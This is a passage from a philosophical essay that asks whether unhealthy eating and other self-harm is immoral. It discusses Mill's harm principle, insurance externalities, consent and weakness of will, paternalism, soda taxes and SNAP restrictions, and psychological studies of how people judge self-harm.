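Mill admits that a person who harms herself may seriously affect those close to her and, to a lesser degree, society at large. In his view, this becomes a moral matter when her conduct leads her to violate a "distinct and assignable obligation" to a particular person or persons. A man who drinks or spends so much that he cannot pay his debts deserves blame and perhaps punishment for failing his creditors, not for his extravagance. He would have been just as culpable if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Similarly, Mill writes that George Barnwell, who murdered his uncle to get money for his mistress, would also have been hanged if he had wanted the money to set himself up in business.

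Suppose we keep the injury to the creditors but replace the vice with something respectable. If the man is no less to blame, the vice was not what made his conduct wrong. We can also keep the vice and remove the injury. Mill says that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. A policeman who gets equally drunk on his day off breaches no duty to the public.

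If a man owes his last hundred pounds to his landlord and spends it on champagne, buying the champagne is still wrong, because that is how he fails to pay. Mill's point is that the failure to pay, rather than the extravagance, makes the purchase wrong.

Mill also counts as a matter for morality or law any "definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or the public. He contrasts this with "contingent" injury, where a person breaches no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no identifiable person except herself. He thinks society can bear this inconvenience for the sake of freedom. The loss of most services that Ann might have performed is a contingent injury. If illness ends her career at 55, other people lose ten years of her work, but nobody would have had grounds for complaint if she had retired at 55 to paint. If society is going to punish adults for neglecting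 themselves, Mill would rather it did so for their own sake than under the "pretence" of protecting benefits that it does not claim a right to demand.

Mill's reply about bad example is weaker. He argues that if the conduct greatly harms the agent, as his critics believe, anyone who sees it should also see the harm and take warning. That is plausible for a drunkard lying in the street, but Ann's nephew sees the pastries thirty years before he will see the heart disease. Mill could say instead that an adult who copies Ann makes his own choice, and that she is no more to blame than a mountaineer whose memoirs inspire a reader to climb. This reply covers only adults, so it would not apply if the nephew were eight.

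Grief is also hard to fit into an account based on assignable obligations. Mill says that a man whose bad habits cause his family grief deserves reproach for unkindness or ingratitude, but that he might deserve it equally for a respectable habit that pained them. Though the man has broken no contract, he has failed to show the consideration people generally owe each other's feelings. Mill excuses this failure only if a more pressing duty compels it or "allowable self-preference" justifies it.

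Suppose Ann's sister lies awake worrying about her. Whether Ann is being unkind depends on how far she may put her own pleasure first, and Mill gives no rule for this. Few people would call Ann unkind if her sister lost sleep because Ann had moved abroad for a job she loved, but it would be fairer to call her unkind if she could end the worry by giving up one dish she hardly liked.

### Affecting people and affecting their interests

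Some people suffer merely from knowing how others live. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, quotes Robert Paul Wolff's remark that the presence of a Catholic or a meat-eater may pain a devout Calvinist or a principled vegetarian as much as a blow to the face. Mill's disciple Morley tried to limit such complaints by proposing to ignore remote effects and the loss of whatever useful things the agent could have done instead. Ten replies that this does not deal with disgust, which affects people immediately and does not arise from something left undone.

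J. C. Rees offered a different reading, in which a self-regarding act may affect other people as long as it does not affect their interests. Whether an act affects someone is a question of fact, and the answer may depend on how sensitive he is, but whether it affects his interests depends partly on standards about what is important. If Ann's neighbour is so squeamish that the thought of her supper spoils his evening, she affects him but may leave his interests untouched, whereas she would affect his interests if smoke from her kitchen damaged his lungs. Rees found support in Mill's statement that people must not injure certain interests of others which ought to count as rights.

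Rees needs to say where the standards come from. According to Ten, he held that interests "depend for their existence on social recognition". Richard Wollheim objected that this would make Mill's principle conservative and variable from one society to another. In a town where most people recognized an interest in having fit neighbours, Ann's diet would no longer be self-regarding, and she would lose the protection against the majority that Mill most wanted to give her. Ted Honderich therefore replaced prevailing standards with the principle of utility, so that a self-regarding act is one that does not violate what ought to be the interests of others. Ten objects that Mill's principle is then no longer distinct from the principle of utility, and Mill might as well have applied utility directly. Saunders keeps Rees's distinction but sees no reason to assume that interests must be socially recognized.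 On that view, the neighbour has an interest in healthy lungs whether or not his society recognizes it.

Ten also doubts that Mill distinguished between affecting others and affecting their interests, because Mill uses these phrases and "concerning others" interchangeably. On Ten's own reading, the important question is why someone wants to interfere, and effects that arise only because other people dislike an act or think it immoral never count as a reason to interfere.

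Both readings rule out the complaints of the vegetarian and of anyone who finds Ann disgusting, but not that of Ann's sister. She wants Ann to live and has nothing against the food itself. Ann's early death would set back her sister's interests on almost any account of harm. So Ann's diet probably puts someone else's interests at risk, and a defender of H has to say that the sister, like a rival who fairly loses a job, can be harmed without being wronged.

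### If Ann had a child

Suppose Ann is thirty and is raising a newborn son alone. If her doctor expects her heart to fail when she is about 65, her son will be about 35. He may lose his mother sooner than he otherwise would have, but she will have supported and educated him. If the doctor expects it to fail when she is about 45, her son will be about 15, and Ann is running a definite risk of leaving him without a parent. Mill would treat the second case as a moral matter, even if Ann ate the same meals in both.

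Ann could insure her life and ask Ruth to be the boy's guardian. That might satisfy the obligation Mill mentions to support and educate one's family, but a boy of fifteen needs more than school fees. If parents owe their children care in person, an insurance policy is not enough, and Ann ought to take reasonable steps to stay alive while he is growing up, though she would still owe this to him and not to herself.

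Substitution gives a less clear result here than it did with the debtor. If Ann ran the same risk by volunteering for a mountain rescue team, her son would stand to lose just as much, but many people would blame her less because she would be saving lives. Mill can explain this, since he allows that a more pressing duty may justify failing to consider others. But then Ann's reasons matter, and her liking for pastry is a poor one. Eating pastry is still not wrong in general, because if she had no son, she would have nothing to justify.

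### What unhealthy living costs other people

Even if Ann has no son, in most rich countries other people would pay for much of her medical care. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than the person who made the choice. Picone and Sloan explain that smokers may not pay the full cost of the harm they cause because of insurance, including health insurance, disability cover and state pensions.

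Manning, Keeler and Newhouse (1989) asked whether American taxes on cigarettes and alcohol covered the costs that smoking and drinking imposed on others. They found that nonsmokers subsidized smokers' medical care and group life insurance, but smokers subsidized nonsmokers' pensions and nursing home payments. On balance, cigarette taxes at the time probably covered the costs of smoking to others, while alcohol taxes covered only about half the costs of drinking. In a newspaper article the same year, Newhouse and Keeler called for higher alcohol taxes so that heavy drinkers would bear more of "the social burden they create". But the costs of drinking included road accidents and the criminal justice system. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian harms someone directly, so the result for alcohol is weak evidence about people who, like Ann, affect others only through insurance.

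NIHCM, an American health-care foundation, reports that most studies put the social costs of smoking below existing cigarette taxes, although the costs of second-hand smoke remain controversial. It attributes the low figure to a "death benefit", meaning that smokers live long enough to pay into Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health-care schemes for older people, but not long enough to collect much from them.

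*Association of body mass index with health care expenditures* estimates that each American adult with obesity has over $1,800 a year in extra medical costs, or more than $170 billion nationally. The total is over $200 billion if people who are overweight but not obese are included. *GLP-1 Use, Downstream Medical Spending, and Acute-Care Burden Among Adults* cites estimates by the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, that excess weight accounts for about 8.4% of health spending in its members and perhaps nearly 14% in the United States. It also cites a higher estimate per person, by Cawley and Meyerhoefer, of about $2,741 a year in 2005 dollars. They used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of obesity, while most studies only compare the costs of people of different weights.

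These figures are an imperfect guide to Ann's case because they concern obesity, and a thin person can eat badly. They also cover all medical spending, including the part patients pay themselves.

Over a lifetime, obese people and smokers can have lower health-care costs than healthy people. *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity* (van Baal, Polder and colleagues, 2008) used a simulation model to estimate costs in the Netherlands from the age of 20 for three groups: obese people, smokers and "healthy-living" people, who were nonsmokers of normal weight. McPherson (2008), in *Does Preventing Obesity Lead to Reduced Health-Care Costs?*, reports that obese people had the highest annual costs until the age of 56 and smokers had the highest at older ages, but the healthy group had the highest lifetime costs. Obesity shortened life expectancy by 5 years and smoking by 7, so healthy people needed care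 for more years.

An unhealthy diet can raise or lower a person's lifetime medical costs. Suppose Ann's diet adds €500 a year to her medical costs from age 30 to 75, a total of €22,500, and then kills her five years early. If her care in those five years would have cost €8,000 a year, her early death saves €40,000, so the diet reduces her lifetime costs by €17,500. But if the diet adds €1,000 a year, the extra cost is €45,000, and the diet increases her lifetime costs by €5,000.

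*A parsimonious model to validate cost-effectiveness analyses on preventive health care* (Gandjour, 2021) finds that the result depends essentially on how much prevention reduces the costs of illness and the risk of death. So the Dutch result may not hold everywhere. If Ann's extra costs were $1,800 a year, the American estimate, they would total $81,000 over the same 45 years. The five lost years would then have to cost more than $16,200 each before her early death saved any money. Economists also usually give less weight to costs further in the future, which shrinks the savings from an early death more than it shrinks the extra costs that come before it.

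Medical care is only part of the cost to other people. An early death reduces that cost by saving money on pensions, which Manning and colleagues counted for smokers. Lost work increases it, but none of these estimates for obesity includes lost work. If illness forces Ann to stop working at 55, much of the loss is her own wages, but other people lose the taxes she would have paid and may have to support her.

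The lifetime figures are a problem for anyone who condemns Ann because of what she costs. If costing the insurance fund money were immoral in itself, her slim neighbour, who jogs every morning and dies at 95, might be acting worse than Ann. A critic could reply that it is quite reasonable to ask Ann to eat better, though it would be monstrous to ask the neighbour to die sooner. That seems right, but it relies on a view about what people may ask of each other, which the cost figures do not provide.

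### Whether Ann harms the people who insure her

Suppose Ann does cost the fund €5,000 over her life, as in the second calculation, and the fund has a million members. On the counterfactual account of harm, she harms each of them by half a cent, since they would have been that much better off if she had eaten differently. It does not seem to matter that the loss reaches them through an insurance scheme. A man who burns down his own barn to claim the insurance harms the other policyholders, even though without insurance he would have harmed only himself. Mill also says that everyone who receives society's protection owes in return a fair share of the "labours and sacrifices" needed to defend its members. He was thinking of defence against injury, but one could argue similarly that people who share the cost of illness owe each other reasonable care to avoid it.

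On the other side, the members bear the cost only because they chose to insure Ann, and if the scheme is compulsory, she did not choose to join. Suppose the residents of a street vote, against Ann's wishes, to repair everyone's roof from a common fund, and then accuse her of harming them by not clearing her gutters. She could answer that she would have been content to live with the leak, and that they chose to pay for it. If this answer fails, people can gain a say in any part of her life by agreeing to pay for its consequences. They could complain about her skiing, her late nights and her decision to have a baby at forty.

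Mill discusses a similar complaint from the secretary of a temperance society, who said that the drink trade violated his rights by profiting from "a misery, I am taxed to support". Mill answers that the secretary's theory of "social rights" would entitle everyone to demand that everyone else behave exactly as they ought, a principle he calls monstrous. But he does not say what he thinks of the point about tax. Someone could reject the theory and still object to paying for Ann's heart surgery.

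The barn owner differs from Ann because he breaks the terms of his insurance. His policy covers accidents, so he has to lie to claim. If Ann's scheme covers everyone, whatever they have eaten, she takes only what the rules allow. If it charged less to people who followed a certain diet, and she falsely said she did, she would be cheating the other members and breaking an obligation to them. On the consent view, what the members agreed to also matters. A voter who supported a scheme that covers everyone has accepted the cost of people like Ann. A voter who opposed it has not, but the state makes him pay, so his complaint seems to be mainly against the state.

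Ann's critics can reply that people can take advantage of others without breaking any rule. If six friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and one orders lobster while the others have soup, the others may fairly resent it. This is a good reply, and it might apply to someone who took less care of her health because treatment was free. But the other friends pay for most of the lobster, whereas most of the harm from Ann's diet falls on Ann herself, through illness and lost years that no insurance can restore.

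We can also apply substitution to the insurance. Suppose Ann pays the €5,000 into the fund, either directly or gradually through taxes on what she eats and drinks. The other members then lose nothing and have no complaint about money, even though she eats as she did before. Their complaint was like the creditors', who would not have minded the debtor's extravagance if he had paid them.

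## Whether a poor choice counts as consent, and when paternalism is justified

Even if Ann pays for everything her diet costs other people, we can use the consent view (C) to clear her of wrongdoing only if her decision to eat as she does is valid. Ann is an easy case, but many people who eat as badly as she does never listened to the doctor, or swore off sweets and then gave in, or ordered a second pizza while drunk. If their decisions are invalid, they have not agreed to the harm they do themselves. They may then be wronging themselves or merely be unlucky, and other people may have more reason to intervene.

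### Not knowing the risk

A doctor who harms a patient without her informed consent wrongs her. Michael Stocker thought that a person who causes himself pain, by contrast, does nothing wrong, even if he was too ignorant to have waived any right. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, who think people have the same rights against themselves as against others, reply that "wrong" has three senses. An act can be wrong given the facts, the agent's beliefs, or the agent's evidence.

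Suppose you have just become allergic to lavender and nobody knows it. If your flatmate puts lavender oil in the diffuser, her act is wrong given the facts, because it will make you ill, but not wrong given her beliefs or her evidence. The same is true of your act if you fill the diffuser yourself. It sounds odd to say that you have wronged yourself, even given the facts, but it sounds nearly as odd to say that your flatmate has wronged you.

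Now suppose you had warned her several times and she wasn't listening. Her act is wrong given her evidence, because she ought to have known. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt think the same is true of you if you carelessly set off your own allergy, and that you have the same grounds for blaming yourself as for blaming her. They regard negligent self-harm as a straightforward case of wronging yourself, and suggest that letting yourself drift into an unhealthy addiction may be another.

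If Ann's neighbour eats what she eats but was looking at his phone while the doctor explained the danger, this view implies that he wrongs himself and Ann does not. Yet Ann knowingly accepts the risk, while he merely failed to notice it. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt could answer that consent works like this between people too. A surgeon wrongs his patient if he conceals a small risk from her, but not if he explains a large risk and she agrees to it.

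But the neighbour's fault looks very much like imprudence, since he should have known the risk. Someone who thinks that people have no rights against themselves can accept these points about his evidence and still call him foolish. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt object that she must then treat negligent self-harm as "morally fine", which they find implausible. She may not find it implausible, since she can still call such self-harm extremely foolish.

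People can also be ignorant of their rights. Hill's Deferential Wife knows what she is agreeing to but not that she may refuse. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt conclude that her decisions do not properly waive her rights, so she infringes them herself when she defers to her husband. They would blame her only if she should have known better, and someone else may be responsible for her ignorance. A grown man who finishes every plate his mother serves, because he thinks a son may not say no, is in a similar position. Because his consent is defective, C does not establish that his eating is morally acceptable, but it does not establish that it is immoral either.

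### Craving and weakness of will

Linda has diabetes and craves a cake. She knows the risks but tells herself, "What harm is there in my eating a piece or two?" Kanygina argues in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* that Linda breaches a duty to herself if she eats the cake, and that her guilt afterwards seems appropriate.

If a drunk or confused friend tells you to forget the money you owe her, you still owe it. Kanygina infers from such cases that releasing someone from a duty must be an autonomous choice, one the person endorses on reflection. If the same is true of duties to oneself, people cannot escape them just by deciding to break them, though Singer had supposed they could.

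Kanygina illustrates this with two people who inject themselves with the same experimental drug. Bob, an insecure medical student, does it on impulse to impress his senior colleagues, and gets severe, lasting migraines. He knew the risks, and his own considered view was that such stunts are unprofessional. Saloni, who leads the project, has one test left before what she believes will be a breakthrough, and cannot bear to wait for a volunteer. She accepts the likely harm for the sake of things she cares about. Kanygina thinks that Saloni released herself from the duty not to harm herself gratuitously, while Bob broke it.

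Ann is more like Saloni, because she has thought about her meals and prefers them to a longer life. Linda is more like Bob. This reverses Aristotle's ranking, which would make Ann the worse of the two.

Kanygina argues that Linda can be responsible for her act even if she was not autonomous enough to release herself, because weakness of will is rarely an excuse. We do not excuse an adulterer for being weak-willed, or a friend for negligently forgetting an important promise. Hypnosis, manipulation or extreme duress would excuse Linda, but an ordinary craving leaves her autonomous enough to deserve blame.

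If weakness of will prevents Linda from releasing herself, it should also prevent the adulterer from consenting to sex, so his lover would be having sex with him without his consent. Kanygina notices this problem and suggests that consent may come in degrees, and that the parallel between consenting to what others do and releasing oneself has limits. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the second weakens the argument, which began from that parallel.

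Some weak-willed acts may also be autonomous. According to Kanygina's dissertation, someone who knowingly takes the worse course without being compelled acts autonomously. If so, Linda might have released herself after all, provided that she fully acknowledged the risk and could have stopped eating. A lot depends on whether she really believed that a piece or two would do no harm.

Kanygina assumes for the sake of illustration that people have a duty not to harm themselves for nothing. Her argument shows how Linda could break such a duty, but not that she has one. A defender of H (an act is immoral only if it harms others) can say that Linda is angry with herself for being foolish and mistakes that anger for guilt.

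If Linda could not resist her craving, it would be cruel to blame her for eating the cake, though we could still ask how the craving became so strong. If a man takes painkillers on his doctor's instructions after an operation and finds he cannot stop, he is unlucky. But if he takes them for fun for a year despite his friends' warnings, he may have wronged himself during that year, on Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt's view, even if he cannot stop now.

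Kanygina also doubts that an autonomous choice is always enough to make harming oneself permissible. She thinks it might be impermissible to start taking heroin, even if the decision is autonomous, because the drug would damage the capacity for autonomous choice that gave the decision its authority. She thinks a person might be permitted to suffer lasting damage to their mind to save a battalion of soldiers, but doubts that they would be permitted to do so to save somebody's finger. Ann's pastries endanger her life, but they don't endanger her ability to make decisions, at least not for many years.

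### Drink

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt often hear an objection about drunkenness when they present their view. Universities teach students that having sex with a drunk person is seriously wrong even if she appears to consent, but no university campaigns against drunken masturbation. If people had the same rights against themselves as against others, the objection goes, both should be wrong.

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt answer that the cases differ in other ways. In the typical case, a man pressures a woman who does not want sex, and she later painfully regrets it. A person on her own faces no such pressure and is unlikely to have such regrets. Most importantly, she stops when she wants to. They imagine a couple, happily drunk on their honeymoon, who want the same things and would both stop if either wished to. They think it far from obvious that either wrongs the other.

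A woman who eats cold pizza after a party need not worry about whether she was sober enough to agree to it. But suppose a drunk man dives into a shallow quarry and breaks his back. He felt no inner conflict when he jumped, yet the harm is lasting and he will certainly regret it. On the symmetric view, he seems to have violated his own right, just as a sober friend would have violated it by throwing him in at his request. Whether he deserves blame depends on how he came to be drunk. If somebody spiked his lemonade, he is a victim, but if he knew how he behaves after six pints, he was careless to drink that much.

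### Soft and hard paternalism

An invalid choice can also give bystanders a reason to intervene. In Mill's example, a man starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Mill would let someone seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river, but only for long enough to warn him, because he is the best judge of whether his errand is worth the danger. Mill makes an exception to this limit for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

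Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists would stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists would sometimes overrule a fully voluntary choice. Holding the walker back for a minute is soft paternalism. Locking the bridge against a climber who has studied its rotten planks and wants to cross for the thrill would be hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would have no reason to take away Ann's cake. He might take away Linda's if she were too absorbed in her craving to think, though cravings are rarely that strong.

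It is often hard to tell whether someone else's choice is valid. Kanygina describes a patient who asks for yet another cosmetic operation and says she wants to look more attractive. She really wants to feel differently about herself, which surgery will not achieve, and if she reflected she would think the risk too great. The surgeon cannot see any of this, though careful questions might reveal it.

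Kanygina adds that people need stronger evidence when more is at stake. If you have knocked on the door of an abandoned house, looked inside and asked the neighbours, you know enough to leave it out of a count of the town's residents, but not enough to demolish it. Similarly, the surgeon may have good reason to think the patient consents and still have to send her to a psychologist before operating.

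A surgeon who is unsure about a patient's consent can usually decline to operate. Someone who restrains another person also acts on a judgment about that person's state of mind, and a mistake may do serious harm. If the walker already knew the bridge was unsafe, he has lost a minute, but if a court wrongly found Ann incompetent and confined her to a clinic to lose weight, she might lose years of the life she wanted.

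### Conly's case for coercion

Under Feinberg's distinction, we ask whether a particular person's choice was voluntary. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people in general choose badly in predictable ways. For example, they overvalue immediate pleasures and expect to escape dangers that harm other people. Kanygina's dissertation cites Conly as arguing that the state may therefore forbid cigarettes or make certain unhealthy foods unavailable. A smoker who wants to see his grandchildren grow up but lights another cigarette has not decided that he would prefer a short life. In Conly's view, a ban would help him get what he wants.

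This is a good argument about smokers who wish they could stop, but it is less convincing about someone like Ann, who has considered the risk and still wants the food. Conly could reply that laws have to be general, just as a speed limit binds even excellent drivers, and that most people who believe they are exceptions are wrong. But then Ann gives up her meals for the benefit of other people who choose badly, and the ban is no longer for her own good.

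Predictable errors also create a problem for C. If a choice is invalid whenever such an error contributed to it, hardly anyone has validly chosen a diet, a career or a spouse, and almost nobody is excused under C. If a choice can be valid despite ordinary errors, many of the bans Conly favours would overrule valid choices, which is hard paternalism. Defenders of C should probably accept that ordinary errors leave consent valid, since otherwise no patient or boxer could give it. They can then say that Conly may have found a reason for a ban without showing that smokers should feel guilty.

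### Wronging oneself does not settle whether others may interfere

A stranger may grab the walker by the coat even though the walker does nothing immoral. Someone can also act immorally towards himself in a way that others must not interfere with. Kanygina's example is Joe, a clerk who has been bored by his job for fifteen years. He is lonely, complains a lot and has never considered what sort of life he wants. She thinks Joe fails morally because people have a duty to themselves to try to make their lives go well.

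Even if Kanygina is right, nobody may force Joe out of his office, and doing so would help him little. She believes that much of what is good for people becomes good through their own choices and efforts. A friend could find Joe a more interesting job but could not make him care about it.

She also explains why wronging oneself does not automatically give others permission to interfere. What a person wants matters partly because people are generally better off when they get what they want, but other reasons can outweigh this one. If a fifteen-year-old wants a surgeon to amputate her healthy leg, her mother should normally refuse, though perhaps not if the girl has a rare disorder that makes the leg feel alien and her life miserable. But a competent adult's will also limits what others may do to her, even when they are right that she is choosing badly. For example, you can know that your sister's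 new partner is bad for her and still have no right to sabotage the relationship.

According to Kanygina, this limit has no place in a person's own deliberation. To decide whether to eat better, Ann has to think about what would be good for her. She can't settle the question by reminding herself that the decision is hers. Her will may therefore make it wrong for her sister to padlock the fridge without justifying what Ann takes out of it. This counts against C, on which Ann's valid choice settles the moral question for her as well as for everyone else. But Kanygina allows that a grave wrong to oneself might justify interference.

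Some philosophers reject duties to oneself because they fear a community that believed in such duties would enforce them, for instance by monitoring people's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts. On Kant's account, such enforcement could not fully succeed, because fulfilling a duty to oneself requires acting from the right motive, in this case self-respect. If a man stays sober only because a court has threatened to take away his children, he behaves as the duty requires but does not fulfil it. Kant's account allows gentler measures, such as an alcohol tax that reduces temptation and helps people form better habits.

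Kantians can also argue that it matters how someone comes to look after herself. Relief from toothache is equally welcome whoever provides it, but finishing a marathon means little to a runner whose friends carried her most of the way. If self-respect is more like finishing a marathon, people have a special reason to resent those who try to produce it in them uninvited. That reason doesn't apply to help they asked for, because asking was a way of looking after themselves.

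The argument is weaker for health, which is worth having however one gets it. If a man's blood pressure falls because bakers put less salt in the bread without telling him, he gets most of the benefit he would have gained through willpower. The argument also depends on Kant's view of what these duties require. If Ann's duty were simply to stay healthy, other people could help keep her healthy without her co-operation, but it would then be less clear why the duty was hers and not theirs.

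### A tax on sugary drinks

Governments can also discourage a choice without forbidding it. Lockwood, Allcott and Taubinsky make the economic case for taxing sugary drinks in *Cigarette tax saved millions of lives. A soda tax could too*, written when seven American cities had already done so. They estimate that drinking a 12-ounce can of sugary soda imposes about 10 cents of health costs on other people, because public programmes and private insurers pay the resulting medical bills.

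A tax of 10 cents a can would make buyers pay for the costs they impose on others, and this need not be paternalistic. In their academic work, the three economists add a second component to the tax for the harm people do to themselves by mistake, since buyers may know too little about nutrition or drink more than they themselves think wise.

Suppose a can costs a dollar, and Ann's neighbour thinks drinking it is worth $1.15 to him. He has overlooked 12 cents' worth of future damage to his own health, so he gains only 3 cents. Since he also costs other people 10 cents, his drink does 7 cents more harm than good. A tax of 10 cents would not stop him, because he would still expect to come out 5 cents ahead. A tax of 22 cents, which covers both the cost to others and his mistake, would stop him, because the can would then cost $1.22, more than he thinks it is worth.

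Suppose Ann also values the can at $1.15, but has already accounted for the damage to her health. Her drink does 5 cents more good than harm, even after the cost to others, yet the 22-cent tax stops her from buying it too. If she valued it at $1.30, she would keep buying it and pay 12 cents a can for a mistake she isn't making. Shops cannot charge people according to how carefully they have thought, so the tax has to reflect the mistakes of buyers in general. The extra 12 cents is close to soft paternalism for the neighbour, but for Ann it is either hard paternalism or a burden she bears for the neighbour's sake.

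In 2014, Berkeley, California, became the first American city to tax sugary drinks, and Lockwood and colleagues report that consumption then fell by more than 20%. The drop is evidence that prices affect what people drink, but it does not show how many of the drinks people gave up were mistakes, since a tax also discourages people making an informed choice.

Mill was suspicious of taxes like this. He wrote in *On Liberty* that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain differs only in degree from prohibiting it, because people who cannot afford the higher price must do without. But he accepted that the state has to raise money, and thought it should preferably tax things that people can easily spare and that are harmful in more than moderate amounts. On that reasoning he could have approved of a soda tax that paid for schools, but he would have objected to one meant only to change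 what Ann drinks.

### Restrictions on food assistance

In January 2026 several American states began barring people from buying soft drinks with benefits from SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Supporters argue that public money for nutrition should buy nutritious food, and that taxpayers otherwise pay twice, first for the drinks and then for treating the illnesses they cause.

The point about nutrition need not be paternalistic. If you give a friend money for groceries and ask him not to spend it on lemonade, you are deciding what to pay for, and he can still buy lemonade with his own money. The point about medical bills concerns costs to others, and if it is sound, it applies equally to a retired banker whose heart surgery is publicly funded. A government that restricts only what poor people buy, to protect them from their own mistakes, would have to show that they make more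 mistakes than people like the banker or suffer more from them. It would also have to consider the stigma of having a purchase refused at the till.

The restriction may also miss many of the people it is meant to help. Suppose a woman spends $300 a month on food, $200 from benefits and $100 from her wages, including $20 on soft drinks. She can buy the drinks with her wages, use her benefits for other food, and drink as much as before. Her neighbour, who has no wages and buys all his food with benefits, has to give up the drinks. The restriction therefore limits the poorest people most, whether or not they choose less carefully than she does.

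## How people judge self-harm and unhealthy eating, and whether they should

The harm-to-others view (H) and the consent view (C) owe much of their appeal to common sense. Most people seem ready to call Ann unwise but not immoral. But almost a third of the Americans in the 2006 Pew survey said overeating was morally wrong, so either many people reject both views or they believe overeating hurts someone else. Psychologists have studied such judgements, usually by describing an act to children or adults and asking whether it was wrong and why.

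### Hot plates and helmets

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking young children about acts that hurt someone, such as pushing a child off a swing, and acts that break a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong in another school or if the head teacher allowed it, and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children distinguished the two by their fourth birthday. They thought hitting was wrong everywhere because it hurts, and that conventions apply only where someone has made a rule. Turiel defined moral transgressions as those that involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people outside the West regard many other acts as moral transgressions.

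Someone who burns her own hand doesn't break a convention or hurt anyone else. *Preschoolers, but not adults, treat instrumental norms as categorical imperatives* (Dahl and Schmidt, 2017) summarizes studies by Turiel, Tisak, Nucci and others of how children judge such dangers. Preschoolers say that touching a hot plate is wrong because of what will happen to the person who touches it. They also think that rules matter less to whether this is wrong than to whether a way of dressing is wrong. As children grow up, they come to regard many risks to themselves as their own business.

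A four-year-old who calls an act "wrong" may mean only that it is dangerous. Dahl and Schmidt asked, more precisely, whether a rule applies to someone who does not care about what it protects. They interviewed 69 children aged three to five and 30 university students in the western United States. The students heard, for example, about a cyclist without a helmet who falls and hits his head. In one version he wants to avoid injuries, and in the other he does not. Other stories were about practical tasks, such as training for a race, or about hurting someone else. Another 30 students later heard the simpler stories written for the children, in which people touch a hot plate or fall while running down stairs. The table gives the percentage of students who thought the act was okay.

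| | The person wants what the rule protects | The person does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Practical task, first study** | 30% | 97% |
| **Danger to oneself, first study** | 17% | 59% |
| **Harm to others, first study** | 0% | 3% |
| **Practical task, second study** | 33% | 77% |
| **Danger to oneself, second study** | 39% | 37% |
| **Harm to others, second study** | 0% | 0% |

Almost no student excused hurting someone else, whatever the attacker wanted. The first group excused the cyclist far more often if he did not mind being injured, so they seem to have treated the helmet rule as advice for people who want to stay safe. In the second group, about six in ten condemned the self-harm whether or not the person minded being hurt. Dahl and Schmidt suggest that a burn may have seemed a more direct result of the act than a head injury did. The students may also have found it hard to believe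 that anyone would not mind a burnt hand. Each group had only 30 students, so the exact percentages should not be relied on much. The children ignored what the person wanted and hardly ever excused either kind of harm.

The interviewers also asked whether each act was "silly" or "mean". Students called danger to oneself silly in 94% of cases in the first study and 85% in the second, but called harm to others silly in only 15% and 7%. These answers fit the distinction between folly and immorality that defenders of H and C draw, but the students had only two words to choose from, and even someone who believes in duties to oneself would hardly call burning one's own hand mean. About half of those who objected to the self-harm also rated it "really, really bad", though they may have meant the injury rather than the person's fault.

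Nobody enjoys touching a hot plate, but Ann gets something she values in return for the damage to her heart. So a student could consistently condemn pointless self-injury and excuse Ann.

### Hurting oneself and defiling oneself

In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013) analysed answers from 331 Americans recruited online. Each participant read four short descriptions of someone doing something harmful or impure, either to himself or to another person, and either on purpose or by accident. In one, a man punched somebody in the ribs. Participants rated each act on seven-point scales. Chakroff and colleagues averaged the damage and anger ratings into a harmfulness score, and the unnaturalness and disgust ratings into an impurity score.

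Participants judged acts against oneself to be less morally wrong than acts against other people. They also rated them as less harmful (3.9 versus 4.8) and less impure (4.4 versus 4.9). They considered acts against oneself more impure than harmful. Socially conservative participants gave harsher moral judgements in general, and the difference was greatest for acts against oneself.

People also judged acts against oneself more harshly when asked how immoral the person was than when asked how wrong the behaviour was. They judged acts against others more harshly when asked about the behaviour. This is roughly what one would expect if people regard intemperance as a vice, since they can do so without thinking that a glutton has broken any rule.

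Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, asked 526 Americans to imagine standing with a friend in front of two buckets, one of painfully hot water and the other of a stranger's sterile urine. Each of them must put a hand in a different bucket, and the participant decides who gets which. Participants who judged their own choice of bucket rated taking the hot water 3.3 out of 7 for moral wrongness and taking the urine 4.4. But the story is a poor test of how people judge acts that affect only themselves, because a participant who takes the urine leaves the hot water to the friend. Dungan and colleagues noticed this and ran a second study without the forced choice.

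In that study, 128 people rated ten injuries, such as a pinprick or a broken leg, and ten defilements, such as French-kissing a cousin or cooking and eating one's pet dog. Half imagined choosing these things for themselves, and half for a friend. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, the injuries averaged 30 for oneself and 53 for the friend. The defilements averaged 49 for oneself and 48 for the friend.

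The result for injuries partly supports H. People think it much worse to break a friend's leg than their own, but if they fully accepted H, injuring oneself would have scored close to zero. The average may hide a disagreement between participants who saw nothing wrong with self-injury and others who thought it quite wrong. The result for defilements fits H less well, though kissing a cousin does involve another person.

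These experiments are even weaker evidence about whether people prefer H or C. The friend has not asked for a broken leg, so hurting him is both harm to someone else and harm without consent. To separate the two views, a study would have to compare a person who breaks her own finger with one who breaks the finger of a friend who has validly consented. If people thought the second much worse, that would support H as an account of ordinary judgement.

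"Impurity" is also a vague label. *Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) cites a review of 158 papers which found that psychologists use "purity" in about nine ways. Someone may find it disgusting to eat a dead pet, but few people feel that way about a second slice of cake, so if people condemn eating the cake, disgust may not be the reason.

### Why gluttons seem likely to cheat

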